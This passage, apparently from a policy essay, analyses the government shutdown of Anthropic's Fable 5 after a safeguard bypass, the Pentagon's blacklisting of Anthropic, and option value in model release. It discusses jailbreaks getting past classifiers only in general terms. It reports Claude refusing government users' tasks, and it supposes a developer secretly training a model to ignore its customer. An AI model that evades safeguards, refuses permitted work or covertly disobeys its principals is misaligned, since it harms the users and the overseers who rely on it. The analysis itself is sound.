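The two sides had distrusted each other for months, partly because of a dispute over the Pentagon's use of Claude. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. According to the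 Post, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

### Two accounts of the same day

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government then reluctantly issued the order. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, adds that senior officials called the order a last resort, after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them.

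Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, said that a narrow bypass had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company called the order a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by leading developers.

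Both accounts could be largely true. Anthropic may have "refused" in the sense that it was still arguing the flaw was minor when its time ran out. The conflict over timing is harder to reconcile, because a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company got 90 minutes and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Records of the calls could resolve the dispute over timing.

Whether the request was reasonable also depends on what officials meant by a fix. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can currently build. If officials demanded that on 12 June, Anthropic could not have complied by any deadline. But if they only wanted Anthropic to block Amazon's technique, the request was reasonable, and Anthropic blocked it within about two weeks.

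### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

These tests are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report added almost nothing to what attackers could already do, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked. A more determined user might have got Fable 5 to do something that Haiku 4.5 can't, and Anthropic itself had warned for months that models this capable were too dangerous to release without safeguards. It responded that outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards without finding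 a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

Fable 5's safeguards include *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Anthropic thinks Amazon's technique got past the classifiers only for requests within this margin.

Nolan also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. Semafor could not establish what evidence there was, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with it. If officials had evidence, they had a strong reason to share it, because Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse and could have searched for the group.

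Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Even a low error rate affects many people when nearly all requests are harmless. As an invented example, suppose Fable 5 receives a million coding requests a day, 100 of them use the technique, and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. The classifier would then block about 99 uses of the technique and 5,000 harmless requests a day.

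Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so users still get an answer. But Anthropic's tests had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the new classifier probably did little to keep those vulnerabilities from attackers. The classifier is more useful if the technique could also have unlocked abilities that only Fable 5 has.

The two sides had no agreed way to describe how bad a bypass was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and proposed scoring each bypass on four criteria.

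| Criterion | What would score high | Amazon's technique, going by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It greatly speeds up even experts | Low, since weaker models could do the same |
| Breadth | It works for many kinds of attack | Low |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try | Possibly high, since the technique seems to have been simple |
| Discoverability | Anyone can find it online | Uncertain, though Amazon's researchers found it within days |

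The June proposal did not include a formula for combining the scores, and a simple average would be misleading. On a scale of 0 to 10, a well-known trick that gives attackers nothing useful might score 1, 1, 9 and 9. A universal jailbreak that only a few specialists could find and use might score 9, 9, 1 and 1. Both average 5, but a hostile government would want only the second. A better formula would count the last two scores only if the capability gain is above some minimum.

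Capability gain also depends on what else is available. If a rival released an equally strong model without safeguards, every bypass of Fable 5 would score close to zero even though hospitals would be in more danger, so a regulator would also need to track the total danger. Because a developer benefits from a low score, someone else should decide the score when the developer disagrees with the government.

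### The same questions for both sides

Neither side fully met the standards of a fair process.

| Question | The government | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Did it give reasons? | The letter contained no details of the security concern; Sacks gave a reason later, on X | It published its objections that night |
| Did it share evidence? | Only verbally by 12 June, according to Anthropic | It published test results on 30 June, but had run the tests itself |
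| Did it allow time to answer? | 90 minutes or several hours, depending on the account | It let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but reportedly added organisations to the Mythos list before telling officials |
| Was there an appeal? | Anthropic could negotiate or go to court, but had no quick independent review | It invited researchers to report bypasses, but announced no appeal for customers whose harmless requests it refused |

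The short deadline is the easiest part of the order to defend. If officials really thought attackers could use the flaw that night, they could act first and hear objections afterwards, as the Chicago food inspectors did. But Anthropic then spent much of the next 18 days taking its objections to the same administration that had issued the order.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Two days later, according to Tech Jack Solutions, House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick demanding the legal and technical justification. S&P Global (2026) reports that a senior Commerce official told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

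The Commerce Department has its own AI testing specialists at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says they tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, their view of the old safeguards supports Anthropic's position, but the public has only Anthropic's account of it. The order would have been easier to defend if Lutnick had attached a written assessment from these specialists.

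The law Lutnick used was also a poor fit. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this rule covers answering a user's questions over the internet, because the user never receives the model itself. The letter relied on a rule about military intelligence users from countries such as Russia and China, but it restricted nearly all foreigners. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one. A British MP said hospitals in Britain had been using Fable 5 until it went offline.

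Anthropic was still right to obey. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, and a developer that ignored every order its lawyers doubted would be deciding for itself which orders were lawful. The legal doubts were a reason to go to court, as the company Legion Legaltech did on 23 June. Such cases are harder to win, though, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from much of the usual court review of government agencies.

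Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make developers less open with the government. Amazon's warning had led to the shutdown within two days of a product it had invested in. The next company that finds a flaw may tell only the developer, and officials would then know less about the risks they want to control.

### Whether Anthropic should have given way sooner

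Until the letter arrived, the government was only making a demand, and Anthropic had to decide for itself whether to comply. The officials' alarm added little evidence of danger because it came largely from Amazon's report, which Anthropic already knew about. If the officials had intelligence of their own, Anthropic should have given their view more weight, and it could have asked to see that intelligence in confidence.

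There was also a practical argument for a short pause. Suppose Anthropic could have avoided the order by taking Fable 5 offline for three days. Refusing would then have meant less expected downtime only if the chance of an 18-day shutdown was below 3/18, or about 17%. Given how badly the two sides were getting on, the chance was probably higher. But nobody knows whether three days would have satisfied the officials. And a company that withdraws a product whenever the government is angry gives officials a power that no law has granted them.

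Anthropic also had options between refusing and withdrawing the model. That evening, it could have made Fable 5 refuse nearly all requests to look for vulnerabilities and promised to review the change within a week. Most customers would have kept access to the model, and the government would have had time to present its evidence. If Anthropic offered something like this and officials rejected it, they deserve much more of the blame. If it made no such offer, Sacks's complaint is partly justified.

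### A legal power to stop a model

In its June protest, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. By October it had circulated a draft bill in Congress. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the bill would let the government stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of harm above the thresholds in California's act, which are 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a danger to the Commerce Department, which would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model.

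Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued that this would make it extremely hard to stop a reckless developer. The Commerce Secretary would have to approve each case personally, and the government would have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work. Each order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Wiblin doubted that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would count as imminent.

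Requiring harm to be imminent can give strange results. A model that was almost certain to kill 60 people next week would qualify. One with a 10% chance of killing a million people in the next year might not, although the expected number of deaths is 100,000. An attack that killed ten hospital patients would fall below the threshold, so a judge could not use this power to stop the model's release.

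Wiblin also objected to the draft's limits on states, which would stop them from requiring developers to publish safety plans, report incidents or accept independent evaluations. Another clause, on the states' power to halt a dangerous model, had no effect as written, but Wiblin thought it was meant to remove that power. Anthropic had said in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* notes.

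In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed a meaningful check, but agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody could use the power. He also said that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds and that Anthropic would rewrite the section on states. He pointed out that a court could stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally as well as from releasing it, which even Mowshowitz called a big improvement.

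There is a reasonable case for giving the government only a weak power. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, noted that a president who disliked a particular developer could easily abuse a strong power. Bullock thought Anthropic's draft was pretty reasonable, but that the power in it was weaker than in the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House. Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved because it had just been through the Fable 5 shutdown, but it also had a commercial interest in being hard to stop.

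However, the draft might not have prevented that shutdown. According to news reports, it would bar other federal agencies from halting a model, but Cimino said it would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. An administration that wanted to avoid the judge could send another letter like Lutnick's. The draft would then restrain officials who used the new process much more than those willing to stretch an old law.

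Wiblin suggested letting state attorneys general ask the same court for an order. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the Commerce Secretary fails to act against a dangerous model, perhaps for political reasons. If three attorneys general could also bring the case, each with an independent 50% chance of doing so, the chance that nobody acts would fall to about 4%. Letting more people bring cases would lead to more weak ones, but the judge could still reject them, which makes the unilateralist's curse much less of a problem.

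Mowshowitz wanted officials to stop the model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. His approach is compatible with Anthropic's demand for a judge if the first order is short. A law could let the Commerce Department stop a model for seven days with written reasons, and require it to show a judge its evidence, in private if necessary, before extending the order. In the Fable 5 case, a judge would have seen Amazon's report and Anthropic's tests by 19 June. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei moved towards a stronger power than the one in the draft.

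### A request to pause cryptography research

The government took a different approach when Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the NSA asked them to pause this research and leave further work to small teams that coordinated closely with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks had been going on since the summer, and that Google was involved to a lesser extent. The companies believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so.

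In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that the cryptography weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had reported them promptly to the government. They had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods, but they announced no pause in testing. They defended the testing as a way to give defenders time to act. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) described this as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing, while VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had paused.

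The joint statement cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution about publishing discoveries that could threaten systems in use, but opposes slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, and nobody can assume that a discovery will stay in one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but readers can judge this argument without assuming that Goldwasser is impartial.

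Goldwasser's argument is strong if foreign researchers are likely to find the same weaknesses themselves. It is less convincing against another fear VandeHei reports, that China could steal the companies' work. A pause would leave less to steal, but continued research gives defenders earlier warning. The best choice depends on how close rivals are and how secure the laboratories are. The NSA probably knows more about how close rivals are, and the companies should give its view on that considerable weight, especially if it can show them the evidence in confidence.

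Because the NSA reportedly made a request and not an order, the companies could accept part of it. Restricting access to the findings addressed some of the agency's concern about theft without stopping the research. The companies also remain responsible if someone steals the work, because the government didn't make them continue.

But a request from a body that can punish a refusal is not entirely voluntary. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's reviews to a secret regulatory regime. After June, any developer would wonder whether refusing a request might lead to an order with a 90-minute deadline. The NSA could make its requests easier to judge by putting them in writing, giving an end date, and stating clearly whether refusal has consequences. If refusal does have consequences, the developer should be able to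 ask for an independent review before deciding.

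## Refusing a government customer's terms

The NSA asked the companies to stop doing something, but a government can also be a customer that asks a developer to supply something. A developer that objects to the intended use can decline to take part, say openly why, and accept the lawful consequences, such as losing the contract. This is *principled refusal*. It resembles the conscientious objection of a pacifist who goes to prison for refusing to fight. Blowing up a troop train to stop other people from fighting would need a much stronger justification.

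Suppose a health ministry wants to buy the model in the hospital example and let it disconnect hospitals from the internet, without asking anyone, during a cyberattack. The developer thinks the model makes too many mistakes for this and declines. The ministry can still buy a rival's model or build its own. If the developer instead sold the model but secretly trained it to ignore the ministry's instructions, the developer would be overruling the ministry while pretending to serve it.

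A refusal restricts a government more when there are few other suppliers. If five developers could do the work and each had an independent 50% chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 3% of the time, whereas a single capable developer would refuse half the time. A sole supplier's refusal can therefore work much like a veto, and such a supplier owes the government a fuller explanation and more help finding an alternative.

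### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its public ones and allowed some offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance with those terms in place.

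In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating a wider deployment of Claude, and the Pentagon insisted that the terms allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found these unacceptable.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that unless it agreed by 5 pm on 27 February, the Pentagon would designate the company a *supply chain risk*, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, which would mean treating Claude as too important to lose despite the threat to label it too risky to use.

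Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even outside defence work. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic under two laws on 3 March. The next morning the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

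### Reliability and rights

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company considers AI too unreliable for autonomous weapons and considers domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. A government should give these arguments different weight.

Anthropic trained Claude and has seen it fail in many settings, so the Pentagon should take Anthropic's warnings about Claude's reliability seriously, especially when a warning costs Anthropic a sale. But the Pentagon knows more about how well people do the same job. If Claude mistook a civilian vehicle for a military one 2% of the time and human crews did so 3% of the time, Claude would be more accurate on average but might still be more dangerous. Crews mostly make separate mistakes, while a thousand drones running the same model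 could all misread the same unusual truck. Anthropic and the Pentagon could test for such shared errors together.

Even after joint tests, someone would have to decide how many mistaken strikes are acceptable. An elected government has a better claim to decide that, within the laws of war, than a software company. The reliability argument is also temporary, because if a later Claude model passed the tests, Anthropic would need another reason to keep refusing.

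The surveillance argument applies even if Claude makes no mistakes. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI changes what surveillance can do in ways existing law was not written to address. Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to piece together one person's movements from records the government can lawfully obtain. Doing this for a city of a million people would take one analyst about 80 years of full-time work. Ten thousand copies of a model, each working at the analyst's speed, would finish in 17 hours. A law written before surveillance on that scale was possible may not protect people from it.

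Anthropic's expertise helps with the 17 hours but not with deciding what rights people should have. That would normally be a reason to defer to elected officials, but the reason is weaker here because limits on surveillance protect people from the government itself, including critics who want to vote it out. Congress and the courts are better placed to set those limits than Hegseth or Amodei. Until they do, Anthropic can reasonably refuse to help with mass surveillance, but its view of people's rights doesn't entitle it to interfere with an agency that uses another company's model.

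Anthropic owed the Pentagon deference too, mainly on how to conduct operations. Amodei accepted this. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes his position that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". The company was not always so clear. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation when talking to a contractor. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

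Offering exceptions by phone would have made Anthropic part of the decision in an emergency, when it would know much less than the commander. A fixed limit is easier to plan around, because the military knows beforehand which jobs need a different system. If Anthropic wanted to allow exceptions, it should have agreed on them in writing in advance.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It accepted all lawful uses, but said the contract and its own safeguards still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. After criticism, it added a more explicit clause on surveillance a few days later. According to press reports, Google reached an agreement in April that covers classified work and has weaker contractual limits than OpenAI's.

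| Developer | Mass surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms it insisted on) | Prohibited, even where lawful | Prohibited, even where lawful |
| OpenAI | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with existing law | Prohibited where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Google (as reported) | Not an intended use | Not an intended use without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no veto over lawful operations |

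The terms differ mainly in who settles hard cases. Under Anthropic's terms, a lawful use could still break the contract. Under OpenAI's rule on weapons, whether a use is allowed depends on the law and the Pentagon's policies, and the Pentagon can rewrite those policies. OpenAI said its contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, which would limit the effect of later changes if a court enforced it that way. Google's reported wording sounds more like a shared expectation than a prohibition.

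In a leaked staff memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He had an interest in belittling a rival's deal, and the safeguards may have been worth more than he suggested. OpenAI planned to run its models on its own cloud systems with its own safety software, and to involve security-cleared employees. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or technically enforce its two limits. A weaker promise that the developer can monitor might therefore protect people better than a stronger one it can't, if the developer is willing to object when it sees a violation.

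### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, because challenges to designations under one of the two laws must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

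| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
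| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond first | Yes, it had prompt notice and a fair chance to respond afterwards |

Lin held that § 3252 covers secret attacks, not a supplier who openly insists on contract terms. Lin also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. Michael's risk assessment warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a battle, but Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Anthropic could have corrected this mistake if anyone had shown it the assessment beforehand. The Pentagon's rules required the assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating the contract, which is a poor arrangement even if Michael was trying to be fair.

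The government dropped the claim about tampering with installed models, but Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, was still concerned that Anthropic trains restrictions into its models and might do so in a future version. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted this as manipulating the product because "manipulate" need not imply a bad motive. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", as Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, but thought the law depended on what the company did, not why.

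This is a sensible way to think about a weapon. A missile defence system that fails because its maker had ethical doubts is as useless as one that fails because of a spy. The majority also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. However, the incident Lin describes involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) also points out that Anthropic had resolved the refusals the court cited. The Pentagon also tests each new Claude model before installing it and can keep the old one if the new one refuses too much. Testing won't catch every rare failure, but being able to keep the old model makes a hidden restriction less dangerous.

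The majority's reading could cover many other suppliers. OpenAI's safety software also blocks some requests, and every major developer trains its models to refuse some things. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding a supplier was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but courts defer heavily to it on both. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warning that a contractor must now agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Henderson thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words described different threats.

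### Why both rulings can stand

The two rulings can coexist because they apply different laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since the law she applied is about adversaries and can exclude Anthropic, while the law before the D.C. Circuit covers any person. The Pentagon needs only one valid designation to remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Lin's ruling still blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider boycott, so a contractor can use Claude for unrelated business.

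The courts' views on free speech are harder to reconcile. If the Pentagon acted only because Anthropic rejected a contract term, accepting the term should have solved the problem. But Lin noted that the government said it feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of the contract, which implied that signing would not have been enough. The D.C. Circuit could reply that a company's resistance to a term is evidence of what it might do later. That is possible, but it does not fit easily with Michael's optimism, the day after the designation, about a deal.

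The courts also disagreed about timing. The law the D.C. Circuit applied lets the Pentagon delay notice in urgent national security cases. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it did not receive the formal determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March. The Pentagon also planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. That plan suggests the Pentagon could have waited a few days for Anthropic's answer, though it doesn't prove there was no urgency, because replacing software takes time. In August, the D.C. Circuit had found in another case that Hesai, which the government had labelled a Chinese military company, was entitled to notice and a chance to respond before the label became final.

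The war with Iran probably made the D.C. Circuit more cautious. When it refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The conflict is a good reason for judges to be careful about ordering the military to keep a product, but a weaker reason for them to accept everything the military says about the supplier.

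On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full D.C. Circuit. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes Anthropic's argument that the ruling extends a law about hostile foreign actors to potentially every government contractor. Supporters of the request included former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. In California, the government had appealed against Lin's earlier temporary order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* reported no further action there after Lin made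 the order permanent.

### What a refusal should cost

The best argument for the government is that it has a mandate from voters, who can remove a president whose military policy they dislike but not Anthropic's chief executive. Knowing a model well doesn't give a company the right to govern its use, and assuming that it does would be an example of what Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy. The D.C. Circuit majority took a similar view, that balancing the risks is a job for the President and the Secretary (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) adds that a military can't plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

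Thayer's concern grows with the number of suppliers. Suppose an operation depends on software from ten companies, and each has an independent 5% chance of deciding that its terms forbid the operation. The chance that at least one will object is about 40%. No military could work like that, so the Pentagon has good reason to want the same terms from every supplier and to buy elsewhere if a company won't accept them.

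But the mandate argument shows only that the government may decide what its forces do, not that a particular company must help. Amodei left the Pentagon free to use other models and offered to make the switch easier, so his position was a refusal rather than an attempt to take command. Going to court was also consistent with accepting the lawful consequences of refusing, because Anthropic was disputing whether the consequences it faced were lawful.

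The case against punishing a refusal is that the government needs suppliers to tell it when their products aren't good enough. Suppose half the models developers offer for a military task are unreliable. If developers flag 90% of the unreliable models and vouch for all the others, about 9% of the models they vouch for will be unreliable. If fear of a blacklist makes them flag only 30%, about 41% of the models they vouch for will be unreliable. The Pentagon would then have much less reason to trust developers' assurances.

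Lin had some evidence that such fear was real. Groups representing government contractors told the court that their members worried about similar treatment, and 38 people working at major AI companies said the measures would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. All of them supported Anthropic in the case, so their statements aren't neutral, but they come from people who might be afraid to speak.

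The size of the penalty matters too. Losing the agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. If a developer saw a 10% chance of losing $3 billion for speaking up, the expected cost would be $300 million, more than the value of the whole contract.

The Pentagon could have protected itself by ending the agreement and, where a refusal might endanger an operation, requiring contractors to use another model. Hegseth's wider boycott added no protection against a faulty weapon, and the government's lawyers conceded that he had no legal power to order it. Congress could let the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose terms don't suit a task without calling it a security threat, provided the Pentagon gives written reasons and the supplier has a chance to reply. Congress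 could also set limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons that bind every agency and supplier, so that the limits no longer depend on which company won the contract.

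## Keeping decisions open to revision

Someone who loses an argument has less reason to keep fighting if the decision will be reviewed before it does much harm. Suppose the developer and the evaluator in the hospital example still disagree about the chance of a deadly attack. The evaluator can agree to a three-month trial without accepting the developer's estimate if the developer runs the model on its own computers and can switch it off. Once the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, nobody can correct the mistake if the evaluator turns out to be right.

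### What it is worth to wait

Economists worked out the value of keeping a choice open by thinking about wild land. A landowner can put off clearing a forest until next year, but can't get the same forest back once it is cleared. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper that year, showed that leaving the forest standing has an extra benefit, called *option value*, if the owner expects to learn more about what the forest is worth.

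The same reasoning applies to AI models. Suppose a model is safe with probability 0.9, in which case releasing it would bring a gain of 100. With probability 0.1 it is harmful, and releasing it would bring a loss of 500. The developer can release the model permanently by letting anyone download it. It can wait until it knows whether the model is safe, which reduces the gain by 10 if it is, because customers get it late. Or it can make a *hosted* release, in which customers use the model over the internet and the developer can withdraw it, limiting the loss to 50 if the model is harmful.

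Permanent release: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

Waiting: 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 0 = 81

Hosted release: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85

Never releasing the model is worth 0, and releasing it permanently is worth more. A developer that considered only those two choices would release it permanently and gain less than half of what it could have.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a general formula. Let *R*(*θ*) be the benefit of releasing the model after the wait and *W*(*θ*) the benefit of withholding it, where *θ* is whatever the developer doesn't yet know. *E* means the average over all possible values of *θ*.

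option value = *E*[max{*R*(*θ*), *W*(*θ*)}] − max{*E*[*R*(*θ*)], *E*[*W*(*θ*)]}

The first term is the average result for a developer that learns the truth and then chooses, which is 81. The second is the average result for a developer that waits, learns nothing and picks whichever choice is better on average. That developer would release the model late, with an average result of 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 500 = 31. The option value is therefore 50. It can't be negative, because a developer that learns the truth is free to ignore it. OECD's *Quasi-option value* instead compares waiting with the best choice that ignores the chance to wait. Here that gives 81 − 40 = 41, which is 9 lower than the option value because it also subtracts the average loss from the delay.

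The next table repeats the calculation with the developer's and the evaluator's probabilities.

| Chance that the model is harmful | Permanent release | Waiting | Hosted release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (developer) | 94 | 89.1 | 98.5 |
| 10% | 40 | 81 | 85 |
| 20% (evaluator) | −20 | 72 | 70 |

The developer team values a permanent release at 94, while the evaluator team values it at −20. But by its own estimate, the evaluator team would lose only 2 by accepting a hosted release instead of waiting. The teams could agree on a hosted release now and find out later which of them was right about the probability.

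### When the ranking changes

A hosted release does well in this example because the developer always notices the harm in time. Suppose instead that the developer fails to notice with probability *u*, and that the full loss of 500 then follows. The hosted release is then worth 85 − 45*u*. This is less than waiting is worth once *u* passes about 9%, and if the developer never notices, the hosted release is worth 40, the same as a permanent release. Criminals who use a model to break into a hospital will try to hide their methods, so a developer could easily miss more than 9% of such cases. A hosted release also becomes permanent if someone steals the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, because the thief can run a copy that the developer can't switch off.

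The loss from waiting matters too. If it were below about 5.6 instead of 10, waiting would be better than a hosted release, and if it were above about 56, waiting would be worse than a permanent release. The OECD chapter discusses a similar problem in climate policy. Postponing emission cuts avoids spending money that can't be recovered, but the planet may warm irreversibly in the meantime. Withholding a model like Mythos Preview has the same drawback, because attackers can use the flaws it would have found.

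Fisher points out that waiting is also useless unless the developer learns something. If its tests catch only half of harmful models, waiting is worth 56 instead of 81. If they catch none, waiting is worth 31, so the developer would have done better to release the model permanently at the start.

Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption is only partly true of AI. A laboratory can't reproduce every old program running in a rural hospital or think of everything a criminal might try, so some evidence arrives only when people use the model. This is a good argument for a small hosted release rather than an indefinite wait.

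Option value can also matter less than more ordinary questions, such as how much weight to give effects on outsiders. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified saving more forest, but mattered considerably less than how the researchers valued benefits to the rest of the world. A developer might similarly find that its decision depends mostly on whether it counts harm to people who never use its products.

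### Arranging a second look

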